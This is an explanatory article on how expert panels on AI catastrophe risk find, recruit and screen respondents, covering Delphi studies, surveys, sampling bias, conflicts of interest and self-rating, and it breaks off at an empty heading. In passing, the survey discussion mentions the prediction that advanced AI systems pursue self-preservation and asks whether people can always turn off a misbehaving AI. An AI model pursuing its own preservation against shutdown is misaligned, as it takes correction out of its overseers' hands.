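# How expert panels on AI risk select and screen their respondents

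## What an expert panel on AI risk does and what can distort its answers

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of people whom researchers ask how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. The method is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge when data are lacking. Analysts have long used it in fields as different as nuclear safety and terrorism studies.

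In late 2025, for example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they do now. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The team warns that its figures summarise what experts believe and have not been shown to be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Judging how far to trust the 21.5% therefore requires looking at who the respondents were.

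### Why the estimates rest on judgement

An actuary who models flood risk can check the model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI, where the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to count, so for the 1975 Reactor Safety Study they broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each and combined them into one figure. That method works when engineers can list the ways a machine can fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended setting, and tests of AI models seldom measure the quantities a risk model needs, so people fill the gap with estimates.

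The other obstacle is time. Nobody can grade a forecast about the year 2100 soon enough to decide whether to trust the forecaster today, and nobody would be left to grade a correct forecast of extinction. A five-year forecast can be graded sooner, but a single outcome in 2030 will hardly show whether 21.5% was a better figure than 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, describes the same problem for forecasts of human-level AI. There are no resolved cases to grade experts on, and skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over. The report cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about when such AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

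### Four ways to ask

In a mass survey, organisers send one questionnaire to a long list of people and summarise the replies, usually weighting each equally. The AI Impacts surveys of authors at machine-learning conferences are the largest of this kind. Such a survey can show the spread of opinion in a field, but respondents never hear one another's reasons, and most people on the list may not reply. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) got 118 completed questionnaires after emailing 8,000 conference authors and offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work.

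A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and, between rounds, showed participants charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments. This is meant to remove disagreement that comes only from reading a definition differently, and to keep the rest. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

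In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for many questions, debate them, and compete for a score. Some may be superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both superforecasters and AI experts. Organisers can easily score forecasts on questions that close within a year, but for longer-term questions they need a substitute, such as rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

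For a small hand-picked panel, the organisers choose perhaps ten to twenty people by name and often have a facilitator run the discussion. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe one at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, where a core group of 10 to 15 experts judged what AI systems could do. Discussion helps when only one member knows a particular system, but it also lets a forceful speaker sway the others, which the facilitator has to prevent. The OECD team tried to combine the benefits of discussion and a survey by adding a meeting to a Delphi-style survey and inviting experts to revise their ratings afterwards. None of them returned to the survey, though several had said in the meeting how they would change their answers.

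### Who is missing from a panel of 100

Each of these formats loses people, and the kinds of loss have different names because they need different remedies. For example, a hypothetical study of human extinction from AI might invite 100 people from a list of recent conference authors. That list is the study's sampling frame, the list or rule that determines who could be invited.

| What happens | People | Name for the loss |
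|---|---|---|
| They never take part | 60 | Unit non-response |
| They start, and the organisers remove them for owning shares in an AI company | 3 | Forfeiture |
| They run out of time before the extinction question | 4 | Item non-response |
| They refuse the extinction question as meaningless | 2 | Item non-response and forfeiture |
| They give a probability | 31 | None |

Unit non-response means that an invited person does not take part at all. Item non-response means that a participant skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Both terms describe gaps in the data, whatever the cause. Forfeiture is the loss of a qualified person's judgement because that person is excluded, stands aside, refuses the question or withdraws. The two refusers therefore count as both non-response and forfeiture. Some of the 60 people who did not reply may also count as both, if they stayed away in protest,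 but the organisers will not know unless they ask.

Omission means that a relevant group or viewpoint is missing because nobody invited it or could reach it. The table does not show who is missing. For example, a list of conference authors leaves out specialists in biological weapons and engineers at AI companies who no longer publish, so they would be missing even if everyone on the list replied.

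Selection bias is a systematic difference between the people whose answers count and the people they are taken to represent. Suppose a panel asks 100 people for a probability. Half would put the risk at 10% or more and half would put it lower, but the more worried people are more willing to answer, so 21 of them give a probability, compared with 10 of the others. The median answer is then at least 10%, even though the full group was evenly split. If both halves had answered at the same rate, the sample would have been small and noisy but not biased. If readers take the result as the view of "AI experts" in general, the groups the panel left out may add a second bias, and no one can tell from the replies how large it is.

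### What bends a judgement

A panel of the right people can still give poor answers, because its members may have reasons other than evidence for what they believe or report. Here, "impaired judgement" means judgement distorted by influences such as a financial stake, loyalty to a group, public commitment to a position, or strong fear or hope.

Money is the most obvious source of distortion. A respondent who owns shares in an AI company, or who draws a salary from a group that campaigns against one, stands to gain from certain answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may hold posts in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the influence of those interests. Anonymity means panellists don't answer in front of an audience, but it doesn't remove their financial interests. A career can distort answers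 in a similar way, though more slowly. Researchers may find it hard to believe that a line of work they have followed for fifteen years leads to disaster, or that a danger their grants depend on is small.

Group loyalty is harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that among AI safety advocates a high "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to signal identity and commitment. That is an impression, and they word it as one. A low number could do the same job in the opposite camp: Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that online debate has turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the insults. Public commitment then fixes people in place. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of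 an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Either would pay a price in reputation for moving to 30%, whatever the evidence. (This is no sign that either is wrong.)

Fear and hope can distort a panellist's answers even when nobody else will see them. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, panellists rated most aspects of a risk only if it fell within their own specialism, and the team acknowledges that people may be especially worried about what they study. Hope could lead someone who expects AI to cure a disease in their family to rate the risks lower.

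Unlike the other sources of distortion, a respondent's values can affect the answer even when their view of the facts is sound. Someone who would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors may expect them to replace us and still answer "1%" to a question about existential catastrophe, because they wouldn't consider the replacement a catastrophe. Scholars have debated this in the exchange around *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Seth Baum's reply to a review of estimation methods. His critics object that definitions of "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as factual. Organisers can avoid most of this problem by asking first whether an event will happen, and separately whether it would be bad.

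Respondents' lack of knowledge can also distort a panel's answers. Of the 111 AI experts who answered Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The abstract gives a figure that implies even less familiarity. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, which Field takes as a reason to explain them better. That may be right, but people also read more about what already worries them, and the sample is limited. About one in ten of those emailed replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Those researchers knew less than the other respondents about standard machine-learning concepts.

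Experts also disagree in good faith. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement in their own results. Experts differ over which groups are exposed to a risk, a factual question that better evidence could in principle settle. They also differ over who should bear responsibility because they weigh considerations differently, and more data cannot resolve that disagreement.

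### When a screen removes an opinion

A briefing can give respondents information they lack. Respondents who honestly disagree will still disagree afterwards and can give arguments for their views. Unfortunately, so can respondents whose judgement is impaired by a stake in the outcome, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

Organisers can try to keep distorted judgement out of a panel through self-classification, group screening or tests of forecasting skill. In self-classification, respondents state their own expertise, camp, interests or bias, and the organisers act on what they say. In group screening, other people decide whom to admit or keep. Any of these methods may remove an opinion instead of a distortion. Suppose the organisers exclude everyone employed by an AI company. They would remove some people whom money has swayed, but also others who took the job because they had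 already concluded that AI was manageable. Losing the second group would raise the panel's estimate of the risk for a reason unrelated to money. Excluding staff of safety organisations would likewise lower the estimate by removing people who joined because they already thought AI was dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how belief can come before the job, since the conviction that AI can change the world is a main reason people become AI researchers.

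In Field's data, respondents who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, with a mean of 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. This could be wishful thinking, but the same correlation would appear if respondents first judged whether a misbehaving AI could be turned off and then sensibly based their wishes on that judgment.

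A keynote speaker declined to answer an early survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The speaker thought the organisers did not understand that all work in AI had failed. A committee could attribute the refusal to an entrenched public position or to long familiarity with a field where many promises went unmet, but the reply isn't enough to tell which.

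In other fields, outcomes would eventually expose a shared bias. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a community of election forecasters always leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would reveal it. There are no known outcomes against which to check forecasts of AI catastrophe, so outsiders can't tell whether a screen has removed a bias or a correct minority view.

### Whether to ask at all

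Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that governments should not use such probabilities, whoever supplies them. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to cite a record of similar past events, but there is none for human extinction by AI. Another is to use a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory covers technology and politics. Otherwise the forecaster can offer only a personal guess, which people might still accept from someone with a good track record.

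Their case against relying on track records compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first reports them exactly. The second never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take a huge number of forecasts to tell from their scores who is better, because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly there. If ε is the second forecaster's floor, the gap between their average scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared error. Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number required grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. For a floor of 1%, that means roughly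 a hundred million forecasts or a trillion, more than anyone will ever make. By the same scaling, a floor of 10% could be detected after something like ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, so the objection is strongest if the true risk is very small.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument would apply even to a somewhat better panel. But they accept forecasts of AI milestones and do not object to estimates of extinction risk as an academic exercise.

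Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy, alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Hickman adds that they allow accountability, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and discloses this possible conflict of interest. The accountability argument is sound for milestones, where the two sides hardly differ, but it does not solve the problem of the hundred million forecasts.

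A stronger reply is that decisions rest on guesses in any case. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as though the risk were small enough to bear, and one that restricts it is acting as though the risk were too large. Not writing down a number only makes the assumption harder to criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement of probability about the same unprecedented event. They would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reason to hold one side's guesses to a higher standard, but both sides would still be relying on guesses.

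The guess does not have to be a single percentage. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about the size of a danger and still agree on which precaution would reduce it most. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and grave contingencies without waiting for agreement on probabilities. The sceptics seem to be right that no choice of respondents can show that 3% is right and 0.3% wrong, and that a policy that depends on the difference is hard to justify. But a ministry that rejects every panel for that reason will rely on the hunches of its own officials and whoever they listen to, and nobody will have checked those people for shareholdings or loyalties, or asked which of their colleagues are missing.

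## Deciding who counts as an expert and how to find them

AI risk has no licensing body or professional register, so anyone who wants a panel has to build the list of possible members. Most studies define "expert" and then recruit by a practical method, such as emailing conference authors or asking colleagues for names. The recruitment method usually matters more than the definition, because someone who fits the definition can't take part if the organisers never hear of them.

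Organisers mostly find experts in six ways: inviting everyone who has published at specified venues, compiling a database, asking participants to nominate others, opening a sign-up form, filling places by profession, and approaching people at an event. Large studies combine several of these. Readers then need to know how many people were recruited each way, but the published paper often omits this.

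### Authors at named venues

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that most earlier surveys of AI experts invited authors from leading conferences in AI, machine learning or computer science. The AI Impacts surveys work this way. The method is attractive because organisers don't have to judge each person's expertise. They choose the venues and dates, which determine the list of names, and a sceptical reader can reconstruct that list.

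The largest recent example is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. The team found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so it built one from arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. It collected 43,325 articles by 165,226 authors, posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four subject categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, picked at random, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260.

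This route admits a very mixed group. A doctoral student who ran one experiment for a paper counts as much as the head of the laboratory, as does a hospital physicist who used a neural network to read scans or a social scientist who studies how people use AI. About a quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents said their job did not "mostly" involve AI. Such a mix suits a survey of what the field thinks, but few of these people will have spent much time on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

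It also misses people who don't publish. O'Donovan and colleagues picked this repository partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, yet 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team warns that researchers' views will become harder to collect as companies, which have incentives to keep secrets, take over more of the research. The choice of categories also excluded anyone who filed papers only under computer security or computers and society, where many papers on AI misuse and governance go. The survey was available only in English.

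Organisers can narrow the list by rank. For their computer scientists, Murphy and colleagues took the most-cited researchers within age bands and those who wrote the top-rated papers at leading conferences. The age bands presumably offset the advantage of a long career, since citations accumulate over time. Selecting by rank produces a more eminent panel, but citations measure a person's influence on AI research and are a poor guide to whether that person has thought about its dangers.

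### Databases, nominations and open calls

Organisers compile a database by gathering names from any source they can find, so it can include people who write no papers, such as a regulator, a bank's head of model risk or a safety engineer at an AI company. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Delphi study of 272 specialists, built theirs from conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals. However, nobody outside the team can rebuild such a list, and it will over-represent people the team already knows or reads.

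Unlike most expert surveys, the MIT study gives readers enough information to see some of its panellists' ties to its organisers and funder. Panellists could be named as co-authors, and many accepted, so the paper lists 188 authors with their employers. Of the 183 outside the core team, about 15 give an MIT affiliation. People who know the organisers may have been more willing to be named, so the share in the whole panel could be lower. Two other listed authors work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study and reviewed its design. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

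In snowball sampling, each respondent suggests colleagues, who may suggest others. This extends the database beyond the people the organisers know of, and is a good way to find specialists known only to other specialists. But people tend to recommend those they work with and respect, who often agree with them. If the first recruits come mostly from one school of thought, later rounds of nomination will add more people from that school, and the panel will show more agreement than there is in the field.

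Some organisers therefore screen the people whom experts nominate. Invited experts recommended 172 further people to Murphy and colleagues, who kept only those who met the criteria for another recruitment source or had more than 1,000 academic citations, or more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers. This screening removed only seven of those who enrolled. The experts may have nominated well, or the criteria may have been easy to meet. A citation threshold also doesn't stop experts from nominating people who think like them, since a well-cited person's friends are often well cited too.

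In open self-nomination, the organisers publish a form and experts put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues did this alongside their invitations. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament advertised on blogs and Twitter, and had hundreds of applicants for 80 expert places. An open call can bring in capable people from countries and professions where the organisers have no contacts, but it can also attract people with a cause or a consultancy to promote. It rarely brings in experts who think the subject is overblown and are busy with other work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned about it than experts in general.

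Organisers can't calculate a response rate for an open call, because nobody knows how many suitable people saw the form and ignored it. They can still report how many people applied, how many they admitted, and how the answers of those admitted compare with the answers of respondents recruited in other ways. The comparison takes almost no extra work if each respondent's record includes how they were recruited.

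### The 272 specialists of the MIT study

Saeri and colleagues recruited through four channels: direct emails to the database, nominations by participants, the public form, and outreach through professional networks. They could track the outcomes of invitations only for the database and the nominations. Of the 826 people invited through those two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

That leaves a good part of the panel without a known origin. If the 163 are all the panellists from tracked channels among the 272, then the other 109, or 40%, came through the public form or professional networks. If the 163 are only those who finished all three rounds, as 214 panellists did, then at least 51 came through the untracked channels. So roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the panel came through the channels most open to self-selection and personal acquaintance. The paper does not compare their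 answers with the rest of the panel's. The data are public, but readers could make the comparison only if the data record each panellist's channel.

Everyone had to pass an entry rule, which the organisers applied through screening questions at the start of the survey. Applicants needed either of the following:

- at least two years in a relevant role, which could be at an AI research lab, a governance or safety organisation, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or in a university post focused on AI governance or risk
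- at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, which could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or widely circulated preprints that others had taken up

All but three of the 272 met the experience condition. Of those, 228 also met the publication condition and 41 did not. The experience condition is modest, at two years. A junior analyst at a think tank passes it, but a professor of machine learning with no interest in risk may fail, because an ordinary university post doesn't count. A biosecurity specialist who has worked on pandemics for twenty years but has only begun to look at AI would also fail. This follows from the team's definition of an expert as someone with knowledge of, or experience in, "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". The definition is reasonable for a study that asks people to compare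 24 kinds of harm, but it also produces a panel of people who have chosen to work on harm.

The team's supplementary tables break the panel down by region and employer. Each half of the table below counts the same 272 people, and the "not stated" rows were calculated by subtraction.

| Region | People | Employer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | University | 102 |
| Europe | 76 | Other research organisation | 54 |
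| Asia | 17 | Other company | 30 |
| Oceania | 15 | Other organisation | 20 |
| Middle East | 6 | Government | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | Frontier AI company | 9 |
| Africa | 2 | | |
| Other | 1 | | |
| Not stated | 61 | Not stated | 45 |

Saeri and colleagues concede that the panel is "not perfectly representative of the expert population", noting, for example, that 79% of it came from Europe or North America. That percentage is based on the 211 people who named a region. Depending on where the other 61 live, the figure for the whole panel could be between 61% and 84%. More than two-thirds of those who answered worked for universities or other research organisations, while nine people worked for the companies building the most advanced systems. The panel assigned those companies much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks, so their near-absence is relevant to interpreting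 that result.

The paper discloses most of this. The team notes that its respondents specialise in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters, and suggests that future studies could re-weight the sample to make it more representative. But a casual reader is more likely to see the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It describes the panel by its most recognisable members: staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, national policymakers, and researchers from MIT, Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and Tsinghua. That may all be accurate, but it doesn't show what share of the panel each group makes up.

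### Places by profession

Organisers who worry that one profession will outnumber the rest can set quotas, a fixed number or share of places for each group. Quotas ensure that small professions are represented, but they also mean that the organisers decide in advance how much each profession contributes to the overall figure. Suppose every machine-learning researcher on a panel of 100 says 2% and every policy analyst says 10%. With 60 researchers and 40 analysts the median is 2%, and with the numbers reversed it is 10%.

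The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most elaborate attempt so far to cover several professions. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. In their account of how the panel was built, Murphy and colleagues report 339 experts, plus separate samples of superforecasters and the general public. Arvind Narayanan, who criticises extinction probabilities, is one of Murphy's co-authors, but LEAP began with questions about AI capabilities and adoption, which are closer to the milestone forecasts he accepts.

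LEAP is sometimes taken for a quota sample, but the method that Murphy and colleagues describe is different. They defined four groups and built a list for each from public evidence:

- Computer scientists are the highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers described above.
- Economists include highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of the US Economic Experts Panel, and people who attended economics conferences on AI.
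- Industry professionals are people credited with work on leading AI models or employed by AI companies that have raised a great deal of money.
- Policy professionals are research staff at institutions that lead the debate on AI policy.

They also invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, and sorted them into the same groups. They drew names at random from very long lists, such as those for industry and policy, and extended a list when too few people took part. The last column below shows the number of respondents to one early survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a total of 277.

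| Group | Initial list | Extended list | Took part at least once | Answered Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 63 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 60 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 57 |
| Policy and think tanks | 367 | 881 | 96 | 97 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 277 |

The columns don't match perfectly. Once people enrol, LEAP regroups them by current employer, so a highly cited academic who has moved to an AI company counts as an industry professional. This may explain why Wave 2 has more computer scientists than the recruitment table. That table also includes only 280 participants, compared with 339 in the paper's abstract, perhaps because it leaves out some who came by referral.

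Think-tank staff made up 35% of the Wave 2 experts, although policy professionals were only 21% of the initial list. Industry's share fell from 32% of the list to 21% of the experts. To correct for these differences, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the respondents resemble the initial list in observable characteristics, and they report that this hardly changes the headline results. The weighting makes the panel representative of the list, and they claim no more than that. But the organisers partly chose how long each profession's list would be. If they had drawn 300 or 900 industry names, each profession would have had a different weight.

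Murphy and colleagues look for prominent experts whom policymakers "would be most inclined to consult". This criterion is clear, and it makes the results useful to anyone asking what a minister would hear from the usual advisers. But it defines expertise by reputation, so if policymakers tend to consult the wrong people, a panel selected this way will repeat their mistake.

Quotas and target groups are among the easier choices to inspect because papers usually report the counts. They less often explain why those groups and sizes were chosen. Who fills each place also matters. "Industry" could mean researchers training the newest models or staff at any company that has raised a large investment round, and organisers who need a few more names will take whoever is easiest to get.

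### People at an event

Experts are easy to reach at a conference or workshop because they are in one place. Many will answer on the spot, and organisers can clear up confusion about a question. Müller and Bostrom recruited this way for part of their early survey, which included participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and another on artificial general intelligence. Other recruitment methods also draw on event lists, as with the MIT database and LEAP's group of economists.

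When a survey recruits respondents at an event, the event's theme affects which opinions it collects. Researchers who travel to a meeting on human-level AI mostly think the idea deserves serious attention, and those who consider it a fantasy stay at home. Murphy and colleagues note that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, experts in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's effects. Money, visas and caring duties keep others away regardless of their views. A published study will normally name the event, so readers can guess at its leanings from the programme, but it seldom includes the attendance list or reports how many attendees declined to take part.

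### Whose knowledge is relevant

However organisers recruit experts, they still have to decide which kind of knowledge the question needs. They have turned to machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI risk, social scientists and skilled forecasters, and each choice has critics.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to how surveys use machine-learning researchers. They mainly criticize the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked 2,778 authors for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In their view, the survey treated these people as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, and training in AI does not provide such access. They add that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in any science, and prevents respondents from describing the risk in their own terms. They draw on the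 sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question in their own survey: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. They see this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by extreme dangers.

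The small share of researchers who named existential risk is weaker evidence about the size of that risk than it looks. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is enormous, and still name misinformation as the greater worry because it is happening now. The share also depends on how answers were coded. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Adding them all to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could fall under several headings. That is still a small minority, but it is three and a half times the share for existential risk alone. The answers also date from June and July 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now.

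The complaint about uncertainty applies more to crude questionnaires than to probabilities as such. LEAP asks its experts for a range as well as a central forecast, so Murphy and colleagues can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. These account for 49% and 51% of the total variation, respectively. An open question about worries can't measure this split, but it does reveal concerns the organisers never thought of, which a list of forecasting questions will not. A study with enough time could sensibly use both.

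There is still a good case for asking AI researchers. They know where current systems fail and which obstacles may soon be overcome, and outsiders mostly learn these things from them later. Researchers also have some influence over what comes next. O'Donovan and colleagues started from the hypothesis that researchers help steer the technology, though they suspect that investors and security agencies may steer it more. Researchers' opinions would be worth knowing even if they were poor forecasters. If a large share of an aircraft maker's engineers thought their new model might crash, passengers would want to know even before anyone had tested the engineers' calibration. But the engineers' average estimate would not necessarily be the actual probability of a crash.

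Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists because telling 24 kinds of AI risk apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. But they also cite research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Forecasters are practiced at turning evidence into numerical estimates, but may know little about the subject until someone briefs them.

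Social scientists have a claim to count as experts because AI risk depends so much on what companies, armies and voters do with the technology. Panellists in the MIT study expected some risks to persist despite sensible precautions, and their reasons were largely economic and political, such as economies of scale in computing and the political power that comes with commercial success. Computer scientists have no special training in these subjects. The choice of experts may matter little for questions about the pace of AI progress, since Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between their four groups. But catastrophe involves more politics than progress does, so groups that agree about progress may still disagree about catastrophe.

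Much of the dispute comes from asking one person to answer several questions at once. For example, the chance that someone uses AI to kill a million people with a pathogen is the product of three probabilities: that AI systems become able to help, that someone then makes a serious attempt with them, and that the attempt succeeds on that scale. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge only the first, a terrorism scholar the second, and a microbiologist or epidemiologist the third. If they answer 50%, 10% and 5%, the overall chance is 0.25%. If the machine-learning researcher instead guessed 30% and 20% for the last two, it would be 3%, twelve times as high, even though the estimate of AI capability is the same.

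The ideal respondent has working knowledge of both AI development and the risk in question, but few careers provide both, so no recruitment method will find many such people. Organisers can instead ask each specialist only about the part of the question they know, or have the specialists discuss it together. Splitting the question only works if each expert understands what to assume about the earlier steps. Organisers can also ask every expert the whole question, but then most answers will be partly those of a layperson.

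Two of the panels answered questions similar enough to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave about a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that year. The MIT panel gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, using the same $100 billion threshold but a million deaths instead of 50. The MIT panel of risk specialists therefore gave a higher probability to an event with a far higher death threshold. Recruitment may not fully explain the difference, because the MIT figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median, and the MIT panel's definition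 of catastrophe also included harms such as the collapse of democratic norms.

### The routes compared

The effects on risk estimates in this table are informed guesses, because hardly any study has recruited respondents by several routes and published the answers from each route separately.

| Route | Typical distortion | Likely effect on a risk estimate | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
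| All authors at named venues | Many academics and students; few people who don't publish or who study risk | Unclear, since many answers come from people new to the question | Venues, subject categories and dates |
| Compiled database | People the organisers know or read | Moves towards the views of the organisers' circle | Sources of names and the number from each, if published |
| Nomination by participants | Clusters of colleagues who think alike | Exaggerates agreement and amplifies the leanings of the first recruits | Number nominated and any filter applied |
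| Open self-nomination | People already worried, or with something to promote | Probably upwards | Numbers who applied and were admitted; never a true response rate |
| Quotas or target groups by profession | Shares that the organisers chose; the easiest recruits within each group | Depends on the size given to each group | Group counts and the stated reason for them |
| Attendance at an event | People drawn to the theme who could afford to come | Follows the theme of the event | Name and programme of the event, rarely who declined |

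## Asking respondents to classify themselves

Once organisers have a list of candidates, the easiest way to learn more about them is to ask. A few extra questions can cover how much respondents know, which topics they can judge, how long they have thought about the subject, which side of the debate they are on and who pays them. This self-classification needs no committee or test, but organisers have to take respondents' word for the answers, and people don't always judge themselves accurately.

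### What organisers ask

The most common question is about expertise. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom put two such questions at the end of their form, after the forecasts. The first was "Concerning the above questions, how would you describe your own expertise?", with answers from 0 (none) to 9 (expert). The second was the same question about technical work in AI. Respondents rated themselves somewhat above the middle of the scale on both, with a mean of 5.85 on the first and 6.26 on the second.

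It is hard to learn much more from those numbers. The form labelled only the two ends of the scale, so a modest person may have chosen 4 where an equally expert colleague chose 6. Müller and Bostrom broke down the forecasts by how they had recruited respondents, not by self-rating, so the paper doesn't show whether self-described experts expected anything different. But they posted the raw data online, where others could check.

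Other surveys ask narrower questions. In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked panellists which of 24 risks they had expertise in. The AI Impacts surveys ask how much respondents had thought about the subject beforehand. Field's survey of 111 AI experts identified respondents' camps indirectly, by asking when humanity should build human-level AI, with four options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Asking respondents directly whether they are worried or sceptical is simpler, but it is nearly the same question as the forecast itself.

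Questions about interests cover employers, shareholdings, grants and public campaigning. Unlike the answers to the other questions, these are facts that someone else could verify, and in some fields a conflict-of-interest committee does so. Nobody can look up whether a respondent should rate themselves a 6 or an 8, or whether their salary has affected their view of the risk.

### Excluding, routing and splitting

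Organisers can exclude people based on how they classify themselves, as the MIT team did with its screening questions. Candidates who want to take part can usually guess which answer will let them in.

Researchers can also use respondents' self-classifications to show each person only the topics they claim to know. A "don't know" option lets respondents opt out of individual questions instead. Saeri and colleagues offered this option when they asked respondents to rate who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it.

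Researchers can also keep every respondent and report the answers of different groups separately, for example industry staff and academics. Readers who distrust one group can then look at the other's answers, but each group needs enough people to give a stable figure.

Some studies go further and give self-described experts more influence on the pooled estimate. The idea is nearly as old as the Delphi method. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, used respondents' ratings of their own competence to compute a consensus. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) described a statistical model for forecasts on 166 geopolitical questions from forecasters who rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. Most forecasters answered too few of the questions to be judged individually, so the model treated those with the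 same self-rating as interchangeable.

### Do the most worried people rate each risk?

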